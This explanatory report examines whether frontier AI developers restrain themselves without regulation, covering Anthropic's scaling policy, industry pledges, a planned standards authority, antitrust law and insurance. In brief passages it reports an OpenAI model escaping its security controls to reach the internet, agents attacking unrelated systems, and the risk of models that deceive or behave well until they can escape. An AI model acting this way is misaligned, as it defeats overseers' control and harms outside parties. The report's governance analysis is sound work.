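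Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic described the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses and the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had seen both benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using the policy.

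Whether this argument justifies continuing depends on how much a careful company improves its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each add about 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. If Anthropic pauses, it removes its own 2 points. Its continued presence is better only if it lowers the other four companies' risk by more than 2 points in total, or half a point each on average. In other words, it must make every rival about a quarter safer. That isn't impossible, but it is a strong claim, and the policy offers no estimate of this kind. (If Anthropic's own development is much safer than its rivals', it has less to offset.)

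Critics objected both to Anthropic breaking its promise and to the content of the new policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility. If Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on what others did, it could have written that into the first version. Zhu's comparison of the two versions found far more commitments weakened, removed or relocated than strengthened, which gives the critics some support.

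Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic does not treat the goals as hard commitments, though it accepts that missing them would reflect badly on it. It has met some of them, and by April it had launched its planned security research projects. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards in October, almost three months early. The goal was to match the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. Public goals can therefore lead a company to act without penalties, at least when it has chosen goals it expects to reach, but these results don't show whether Anthropic would accept a costly delay.

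### What can make a promise bind

Reputation gives a company a reason to keep a promise that no regulator enforces. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that when candidates join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in, which would mislead other employers about its importance. Reputation also works only on conduct that people can see, so a company that neglects its internal security may lose no recruits or customers until someone breaks in.

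Anthropic gives at least 200 employees its unredacted Risk Reports, accepts anonymous reports of violations, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. But the company investigates reported violations itself and doesn't have to publish what it finds. Employees who own shares may also lose money if a complaint delays a model.

Self-reporting sometimes works. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but the company was able to resolve a breach partly by relaxing the rule.

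A contract can turn a voluntary practice into a duty. For example, a customer could require a developer to follow the developer's published policy, and could seek compensation for a breach. But customers mostly protect themselves, and many catastrophic risks fall on people outside the contract. Contracts with evaluators serve the public interest better, but the developer negotiates those too. METR's agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but allowed METR to disclose that redactions had been made.

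Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This allows the board to accept a costly delay but doesn't require it to, and the board can also approve a weaker safety policy. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the board balances these interests.

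Consumer-protection law can penalise false promises. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. A developer that advertised safety tests it never ran would be an obvious target. Statements to investors carry similar risks, so it matters that Anthropic's threshold decision appears in its share prospectus. However, these laws only require honesty, so a company can truthfully announce that it has crossed a dangerous threshold and then carry on. They may even encourage vagueness, since "we aim to test our models" is much harder to prove false than "we test every model for four weeks". The restraint is also not purely private, since the state gives force to companies' promises through a public authority or court.

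### Did companies keep their earlier pledges?

The largest test of such promises so far concerns eight commitments that companies made to the White House, most of them in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company used outside testers or reported its models' limitations. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described.

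The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%. The six signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Large frontier developers probably have more to report and more staff to report it, so these scores don't show that membership made the companies more careful.

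On six of the eight commitments, at least one company scored 100%. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numerical values someone would need to steal to copy a model, with an average of 17% across three indicators. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero in this area, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored any points.

A zero doesn't mean that a company had poor security. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a careful company might have good reasons to keep its defences secret. Some signatories, as Wang and colleagues note, mostly don't develop models, so a promise to protect model weights had little relevance to them. The scoring can also err in a company's favour, because it relied on the company's own account and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the pledges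 had changed anyone's behaviour, since a company that had always hired outside testers would still score a point for doing so.

In May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific promise at the AI summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with published policies: ten of the original sixteen signatories, plus Magic and Nvidia. In June 2026, the AI Safety Index still found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai, although both had signed (Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu).

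The Seoul pledge coincided with a big increase in published safety policies, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released one before the summit. Publication was the easiest part to check. The harder promise, to stop if safeguards prove inadequate, is hard to reconcile with policies that now make stopping depend on what competitors do. Governments also organised both sets of pledges, so they are poor evidence of what companies would do without state pressure.

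### The steps of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced three limits on its own work that went beyond anything its policy clearly required:

- It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse.
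- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei described this as an experiment.

Anthropic is delaying its next model and moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. By contrast, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around its security controls and reached the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

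The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require of every developer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, links the gap to pressure from investors to keep pace. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month. Shortly before the announcement, Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

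The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because research continues while the training run waits, so the run can start later with better methods.

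The waiting period would have a larger effect because it applies again with each new model. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that 14-day waits would delay artificial superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days. It uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so it does not independently confirm Lifland's estimates. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

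*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would gain about a year. This suggests that limiting research matters far more than moving the date of one training run.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. But Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements can be right. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it, while the world would gain only a few days. This gap between what the company loses and what the public gains is a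 good reason to doubt that companies will restrain themselves much further on their own.

The estimates measure only time, but Anthropic also wants to use the delay to protect its next model better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei says the company has already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If the security and alignment work prevents a theft or a loss of control, a delay of 2 to 3 days greatly understates its value.

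### What one company can achieve alone

A company acting alone can delay a dangerous capability only by as much as its lead over its nearest rival. Suppose Anthropic would reach the capability on day 300 and its nearest rival on day 360. If Anthropic slows its research enough to arrive 42 days late, the capability is delayed by the full 42 days. If Anthropic arrives 90 days late, the rival gets there first on day 360, so the delay is only 60 days. If the rival would have arrived on day 280 anyway, slowing Anthropic's research would not delay the capability.

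A lead of a few months brings small gains. Lifland and the AI Futures Project think very low risk would require many years of slowdown, which no single company could provide. Amodei hopes for a much shorter slowdown but also wants rules that cover every frontier developer.

Other benefits depend less on rivals. A company that monitors its internal models closely lowers the chance that one of them escapes its control, even if every competitor is careless. A pause on releases, by contrast, keeps a new capability away from malicious users only until another developer offers something similar with weaker safeguards, so its protection against misuse may last weeks or months.

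A company can also influence others by its example, and a tested waiting period would be easier for a rival to copy or a legislature to require. Amodei argues that a leading company has more influence over its rivals, but Mowshowitz points to a cost, which is that staying in the lead also pushes them to go faster. The example helps only if rivals copy the company's restraint more than they speed up to match its pace. It isn't yet clear from the record which effect is larger. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass people on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, but OpenAI had delayed its own training two months earlier, after a security failure.

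## Industry bodies: the Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards authority

A developer that slows down alone can lose much of its lead while the public gains only a few days. An industry body could improve that tradeoff by getting several developers to accept the same limit at the same time. The Frontier Model Forum has brought the largest American developers together since 2023, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a more ambitious body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

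### What a collective body adds

Common standards make different developers' promises comparable. If one developer spends two days checking whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, and another spends six weeks, both can truthfully say that they tested for it. Outsiders could compare the two tests much more easily if both developers used the same protocol.

Developers also gain from sharing information about threats, because attackers move between models. Criminals who find a trick that gets past Anthropic's filters will probably try it on Google's models next, and a warning from Anthropic gives Google a chance to block the trick before they do.

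Assurance that rivals will bear the same cost is the hardest thing to provide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gains $40 million in customer trust and avoided accidents by holding a model back for 30 days of testing. Waiting costs it $20 million if its rival also waits, but $100 million if the rival releases. If the developer thinks its rival will wait with probability q, its expected cost in millions of dollars is 100 − 80q, which is less than the $40 million gain only if q is above 0.75. A developer that is only 60% sure its rival will wait therefore releases, though it would wait if it were certain.

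An industry body can raise q, the developer's confidence that its rival is waiting, by checking that the rival is doing so. It can also penalise members that don't wait. With a $20 million penalty, the developer waits if 100 − 80q is below 60, so it only needs to be more than 50% confident.

Now suppose a developer outside the body never waits and takes customers from members that do, so that waiting costs each member $60 million even when all the others wait. Members would then be better off releasing early, however much they trusted each other, unless the penalty for doing so was above $20 million. A body without sanctions can therefore survive mild distrust between its members, but it might not survive even one strong outside competitor.

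### Competition law

The more firmly developers commit to a joint slowdown, the more likely it is to be illegal in the US. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat some kinds as automatically illegal, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause in developing and releasing models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

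*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still delays another company's product. A formal agreement between the developers is the riskiest version. The commitment, verification and penalties that would make a pause work are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement existed.

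Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the market, but a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

This complicates the dependence claim, because a strong, well-enforced law may be keeping private restraint weak. Congress could remove the problem by requiring developers to pause at set thresholds, since developers obeying a statute would not be conspiring, but the restraint would then come from the state. If regulators instead published guidance allowing some safety agreements, private restraint would depend on the state's permission but not on its threats.

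### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum's news list shows no later additions. The Forum is a non-profit that its member companies fund and govern.

Much of the Forum's work is writing down shared practices. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026. The technical reports follow the steps of a frontier safety policy fairly closely. They cover risk categories and thresholds, capability assessments, safeguards, external assessments, and the management of advanced cyber risks. A developer writing its first policy could save a lot of time by starting from them. Members' own policies still differ in quality, as their grades in the AI Safety Index show.

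In March 2025, the Forum announced an agreement under which its members share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI. It published a progress update in February 2026 and a brief on information sharing, incident reporting and incident response in May 2026. This sharing can work without penalties, because a member loses little by warning the others about an outside attacker and might need their warning next time. A company has less reason to report its own embarrassing failures. Outsiders also can't easily judge how well the sharing works, since much of its value depends on keeping the details from attackers.

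The Forum's founding companies and several philanthropists launched the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million to pay for outside research. The fund began its first round of grants in April 2024, and the Forum announced new recipients in December 2025.

The Forum cannot make a member run a test, admit an auditor or delay a release. A company can help write a technical report and then ignore its advice, and the Forum cannot fine it for doing so. The Forum also has no authority over developers that never joined. In the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the four companies that belong to the Forum averaged 2.07 out of 4.3, while the five outside it averaged 0.64. As with the White House pledges, this difference doesn't show that membership made companies more careful. Raising members' standards does little to prevent deliberate misuse if outsiders' models are capable enough to do harm.

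### The plan for a standards authority

On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a stronger body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers in the US. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that writes rules for its members and checks that they follow them. It does this under a public supervisor.

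Under Hassabis's proposal, the body would set benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models. Developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later build secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process had proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign models and those with downloadable weights, would have to pass before deployment in the US. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown.

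Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted something stricter. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) compares his preferred approach to the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency that could block a release from its first day.

In September, Digital Journal's AFP report *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) confirmed that OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight, after a draft White House order stalled. They hoped to launch the body, called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

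The most detailed summary of that report is in Chinese, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary pledges, which could be valuable because many of them are vague.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some in the group doubted that it had enough resources. For senior posts, the group was considering people including the former White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, though it had not yet approached everyone on its list.

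The founders did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, although the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. The membership rules were unsettled. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers. As of early December 2026, the three companies had apparently neither launched the authority nor published its rules.

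### How it compares with FINRA

The planned authority borrows FINRA's general form, but so far it lacks most of what gives FINRA power over its members.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Authority as reported, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | US law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to join | Voluntary review at first, later a condition of US deployment | No legal duty to join; Meta and many open developers outside the first round |
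| Public supervisor | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Federal oversight | None |
| Rules | FINRA writes them and the SEC approves most of them | Testing protocols, partly in cooperation with federal agencies | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |
| Checks | FINRA examines firms' records and conduct | The body reviews models before release | Outside testers and auditors; the authority's own role is undecided |
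| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Once review is mandatory, no US deployment for a model that fails | Not set out |

The threat of expulsion is the strongest part of the FINRA model, and it depends on a law that requires membership. A broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public. A developer that the new authority expelled would lose only its badge and could keep selling its models. Without a similar law, a private body could make expulsion as severe only if large customers or insurers refused to deal with developers that lacked the badge.

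FINRA has often looked lenient even with that power. Kahn cites a former head of enforcement who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as restricted, to warn investors about them. In the first year, it applied the label to none, though a consultancy that advises securities lawyers found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. (Lawyers who sue brokers benefit from findings like this, so some caution is reasonable.)

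The SEC's supervision may still make FINRA stricter. Outsiders can complain to the SEC, which can change FINRA's rules or overturn its decisions. If the AI authority let a founding company skip a test, a critic could appeal only to the press and Congress.

### Design advice and objections

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say a body inspired by FINRA could work if its designers protect it from the companies that fund it. They compare industry funding to banks paying credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit this conflict of interest by giving public representatives more board seats than the industry, but those representatives' interests can shift over time.

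The proposal's main recommendation is to separate three jobs and fund them differently. Only non-industry money should fund the standards that define a safe or well-tested model. Developers should pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest should carry out the evaluations. A body like this would still be private governance but hardly industry self-governance, since developers would no longer set the limits. The proposal doesn't name a funder for the standards, and that money may be hard to find when the government has stepped back.

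They also want developers to commit both money and access for several years in a single agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result. The access should include unreleased internal models. This would close a large gap in Hassabis's proposal, which places the review shortly before release, when an internal model could already have caused harm.

Two further recommendations apply to a body that tests every frontier model. It should set rules for handling classified findings before it has any, because it will learn things that foreign spies want. It should also certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single test result, because models change and the science of testing them is immature.

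The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary review but wants a precise plan for making it mandatory, which the September version lacks. A developer might join a voluntary body partly to help write rules it expects to become law, and that reason is weaker if no law is coming.

Steele (2026) raises a broader objection in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive American think tank. Steele argues that self-regulatory organisations can do a narrow job in finance but can't replace public oversight, and that the same applies to AI. This is an objection to relying on the authority alone. It doesn't show that the US would be better off without one while Congress debates, unless having one makes Congress less likely to act.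 That could happen if legislators who don't want to regulate cite the authority as a reason to wait.

Steele also worries that regulation will entrench a few established companies and harm the public, and 李 reports the same fear within the industry, especially about developers of open models. Shared standards can favour large companies. Testing and audits that cost $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company earning $20 billion and 20% from one earning $100 million. The founders could also choose tests that suit their own models.

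Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this. It exempts models below the frontier, so most start-ups and academics would pay nothing, and it gives representatives of open-source AI a place on the board. But the exemption ends just as a challenger catches up with the leaders, which is when the leaders have most reason to slow it down. Scaling fees to revenue and keeping founders out of decisions about a rival's model would help more. Some extra cost for newcomers is hard to avoid, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

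### The statements of 12 September

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four large developers endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that AI was now speeding up its own development, and cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk replied that Amodei was right, Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, and Hassabis said that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

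Amodei proposed three steps:

- Frontier developers would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that the evaluators could check whether companies keep their commitments.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes evaluators with offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and that it didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He is probably right about evaluators, because a company can admit them on its own. Amodei thought some forms of coordination on pace were legally difficult and would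 need government support, which fits Felstead's analysis.

By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. They could provide the assurance that collective restraint requires, since a rival that doubts the company's word may believe an outsider who works in Anthropic's offices. But the evaluators can only report that a company is going too fast, and only as far as their contract allows, so somebody else has to decide how to respond.

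The statements also drew suspicion. David Sacks, a former AI official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls were a bid for regulatory capture or an election ploy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. A joint slowdown can benefit the leading company if it preserves that company's lead. This is a reason to let outsiders set the pace, though it doesn't make a slower pace less useful.

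### A shared limit based on perplexity

OpenAI has since proposed a more specific form of coordination. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits based partly on a measure called perplexity. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on developers to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Developers would need adequate safeguards before each step up, and for the first limit they would have to reach a concrete milestone in monitoring how their AI behaves.

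Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. If a model gives the correct fragment a probability of 1/4 each time, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports OpenAI's loss figures, measured on internal code that the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 (e^0.99) and 2.1 (e^0.76). One advantage of the measure is that it is available before a company has turned the model into a product.

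Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and two main objections. One was that each company measures loss on its own code, so the numbers aren't comparable. For example, the same model might have a loss of 0.70 on one company's repetitive code and 0.85 on another's more varied code. A ceiling set at a loss of 0.76 would then stop the first company but let the second continue. A standards authority could fix this by keeping a common set of secret text for measuring loss, like the secret tests that Hassabis wants.

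Kaplan's other objection, which is harder to fix, is that perplexity captures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs and can greatly improve it. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. If developers agreed to cap pretraining alone, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

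A perplexity limit could still be useful as one of several triggers, alongside tests of the finished model. OpenAI's two essays don't name an outside verifier, whereas Kaplan's reply includes embedded evaluators. Without an outside check, each company would measure its own distance from the limit and decide whether it had crossed it.

### Which commitments bind anyone

Neither the September statements nor OpenAI's proposal creates a legal duty, and Kaplan's reply didn't commit Anthropic to a perplexity limit. The planned authority won't bind anyone until it has members and rules. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement, but it doesn't limit what they build or release. Contracts with embedded evaluators can create legal duties, but only on terms the developer accepted.

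Wider pledges have the same weakness. On 29 September, the leaders of several companies, including Meta and xAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. According to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, it creates no legally binding rules. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes them as pledges. The accord does at least cover Meta and xAI, which are unlikely to be early members of the standards authority.

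The authority's founders could go further without a new law. For example, each member could deposit $200 million and forfeit part of it if an independent auditor found that the company had released a frontier model without the agreed tests. A penalty for skipping a test probably carries less antitrust risk than a penalty for developing too quickly, because a company that tests promptly can still release as many models as it likes.

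## Insurers and investors as sources of restraint

Insurers and investors, like an industry body, could penalize a developer for skipping a safety test. Both have a financial reason to care how a developer behaves, because they could lose money if its model causes harm. The strength of that reason depends on how much of the harm would reach them, and in a catastrophe they would bear surprisingly little of it.

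### How an insurer can govern

Suppose a developer pays $10 million a year for liability cover, and its insurer works out that $2 million of outside testing would cut expected claims by $3 million. The insurer can offer to lower the premium by $2.5 million if the developer runs the tests, which would leave each of them $500,000 better off. The insurer also has a reason to look for such tests before its competitors do, because a competitor that found them first could offer a cheaper policy.

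In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that incentives like these can sometimes lead insurers to regulate safety better than governments do. A shorter version for the Cato Institute describes how insurers question applicants, inspect sites, pool claims data, and adjust each customer's premium as its record changes. Insurers also give advice, as when pollution insurers send engineers to examine landfills and tell the operators what to fix.

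After an accident, an insurer investigates the claim, and it can cancel the insurance policy if the customer lied when applying. This could make a developer's safety policy more binding. A developer that told its insurer it tests every model for four weeks, but then tested one for only two, might lose its cover after an accident.

Refusing cover can work almost like a ban. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from an American think tank, gives the example of Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance, so when the US and its European allies cut off access to that insurance in 2012, Iran's exports fell sharply. Governments arranged that refusal, so the example is better evidence that insurance is powerful than that insurers act independently. Insurers acted more on their own in fire safety.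 They founded the association that writes the main American fire codes, which state and local governments later made law.

### Whether insurance makes companies more careful

Insurance also gives a company a reason to take less care, because the insurer pays for part of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers' safety rules mostly just limit the moral hazard that insurance itself creates.

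For example, an uninsured developer might spend $10 million a year on safety. If it bought insurance that came with no conditions, it would cut this to $4 million, but the insurer's conditions raise it to $8 million. The insurer can truthfully claim credit for $4 million of safety work, yet the developer is still less careful than it was without insurance. Insurance would be a source of restraint only if its conditions pushed spending above $10 million.

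In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurance has a net regulatory effect, meaning that it reduces harm overall. Trout expects little such effect for ordinary product accidents, since customers and courts already punish companies for those. The potential is greater for catastrophes that harm people outside the market, where customers exert less pressure and managers tend to underestimate rare disasters. In frontier AI, founders are also overconfident, companies race for market share, and safety research helps competitors as much as the company that pays for it. An insurer that covered several developers would benefit from such research whichever of them used it.

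Trout works for an AI insurer, which did not fund the research. Trout thinks insurers will do little to restrain developers unless governments require them to buy catastrophe cover.

The record of cyber insurance supports the sceptics. CSIS summarises work by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and that their security requirements stayed shallow and poorly enforced. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped to finance further attacks. CSIS replies that these insurers never had the tools to see inside their customers' systems, and that AI insurers could do better with outside auditors and shared incident data. That is plausible, but cyber insurers had about 20 years and a clear financial incentive to build such tools.

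### What insurance can price

A catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year has an expected cost of $1 billion a year. Even if the developer is legally liable for all of it, neither the developer nor its insurer faces anything close to that amount.

| Who bears the cost | Most they could pay | Expected yearly cost | Yearly gain from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
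| Everyone together | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Developer that can pay $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| Insurer with a $1 billion limit | $1 billion | $1 million | $500,000 |

A $20 million inspection programme that halved the risk would be an excellent investment for society and a good one for the developer, but the insurer would lose money by paying for it. The developer has 100 times as much at stake as its insurer. An insurer might still help a rich developer that misjudges its own risk, but it adds little to that developer's financial incentive to reduce it.

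By contrast, a small developer that could pay only $50 million before going bankrupt would itself bear an expected cost of $50,000 a year from the catastrophe. A $1 billion policy would bring in an insurer with 20 times as much to lose. Trout similarly expects insurers to meaningfully increase small developers' ability to pay, but not to add much to that of the largest ones.

Insurers have more reason to care about smaller, more frequent accidents. If the developer also has a 2% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of damage, its insurer expects to pay $20 million a year, or 20 times what it expects to pay for the catastrophe. The insurer might then demand better monitoring, which would reduce both risks if poor monitoring could also lead to the catastrophe. This indirect benefit may be the most that insurers can do to prevent the worst outcomes. It disappears if the catastrophe has different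 causes, such as a model that behaves well until it has a chance to escape.

Higher limits would help only up to a point. Trout estimates that the largest insured companies have total cover of no more than about $20 billion, and that American property and casualty insurers hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus capital. One $1 trillion catastrophe would use up roughly nine-tenths of that surplus. Insurers cannot price human extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim.

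### AI exclusions and specialist cover

In 2025 and 2026, many American insurers asked state regulators to let them stop covering AI. Regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests by April 2026, according to reporting by The Information that CSIS cites. More than 60 insurance groups have filed for exclusions, mostly using standard templates that became available in January. W.R. Berkley's much broader wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its coverage if a plaintiff merely alleged that AI was involved.

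Some insurers wanted only the option to exclude AI. AIG obtained it but said it had no current plans to use it. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. A month later, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI.

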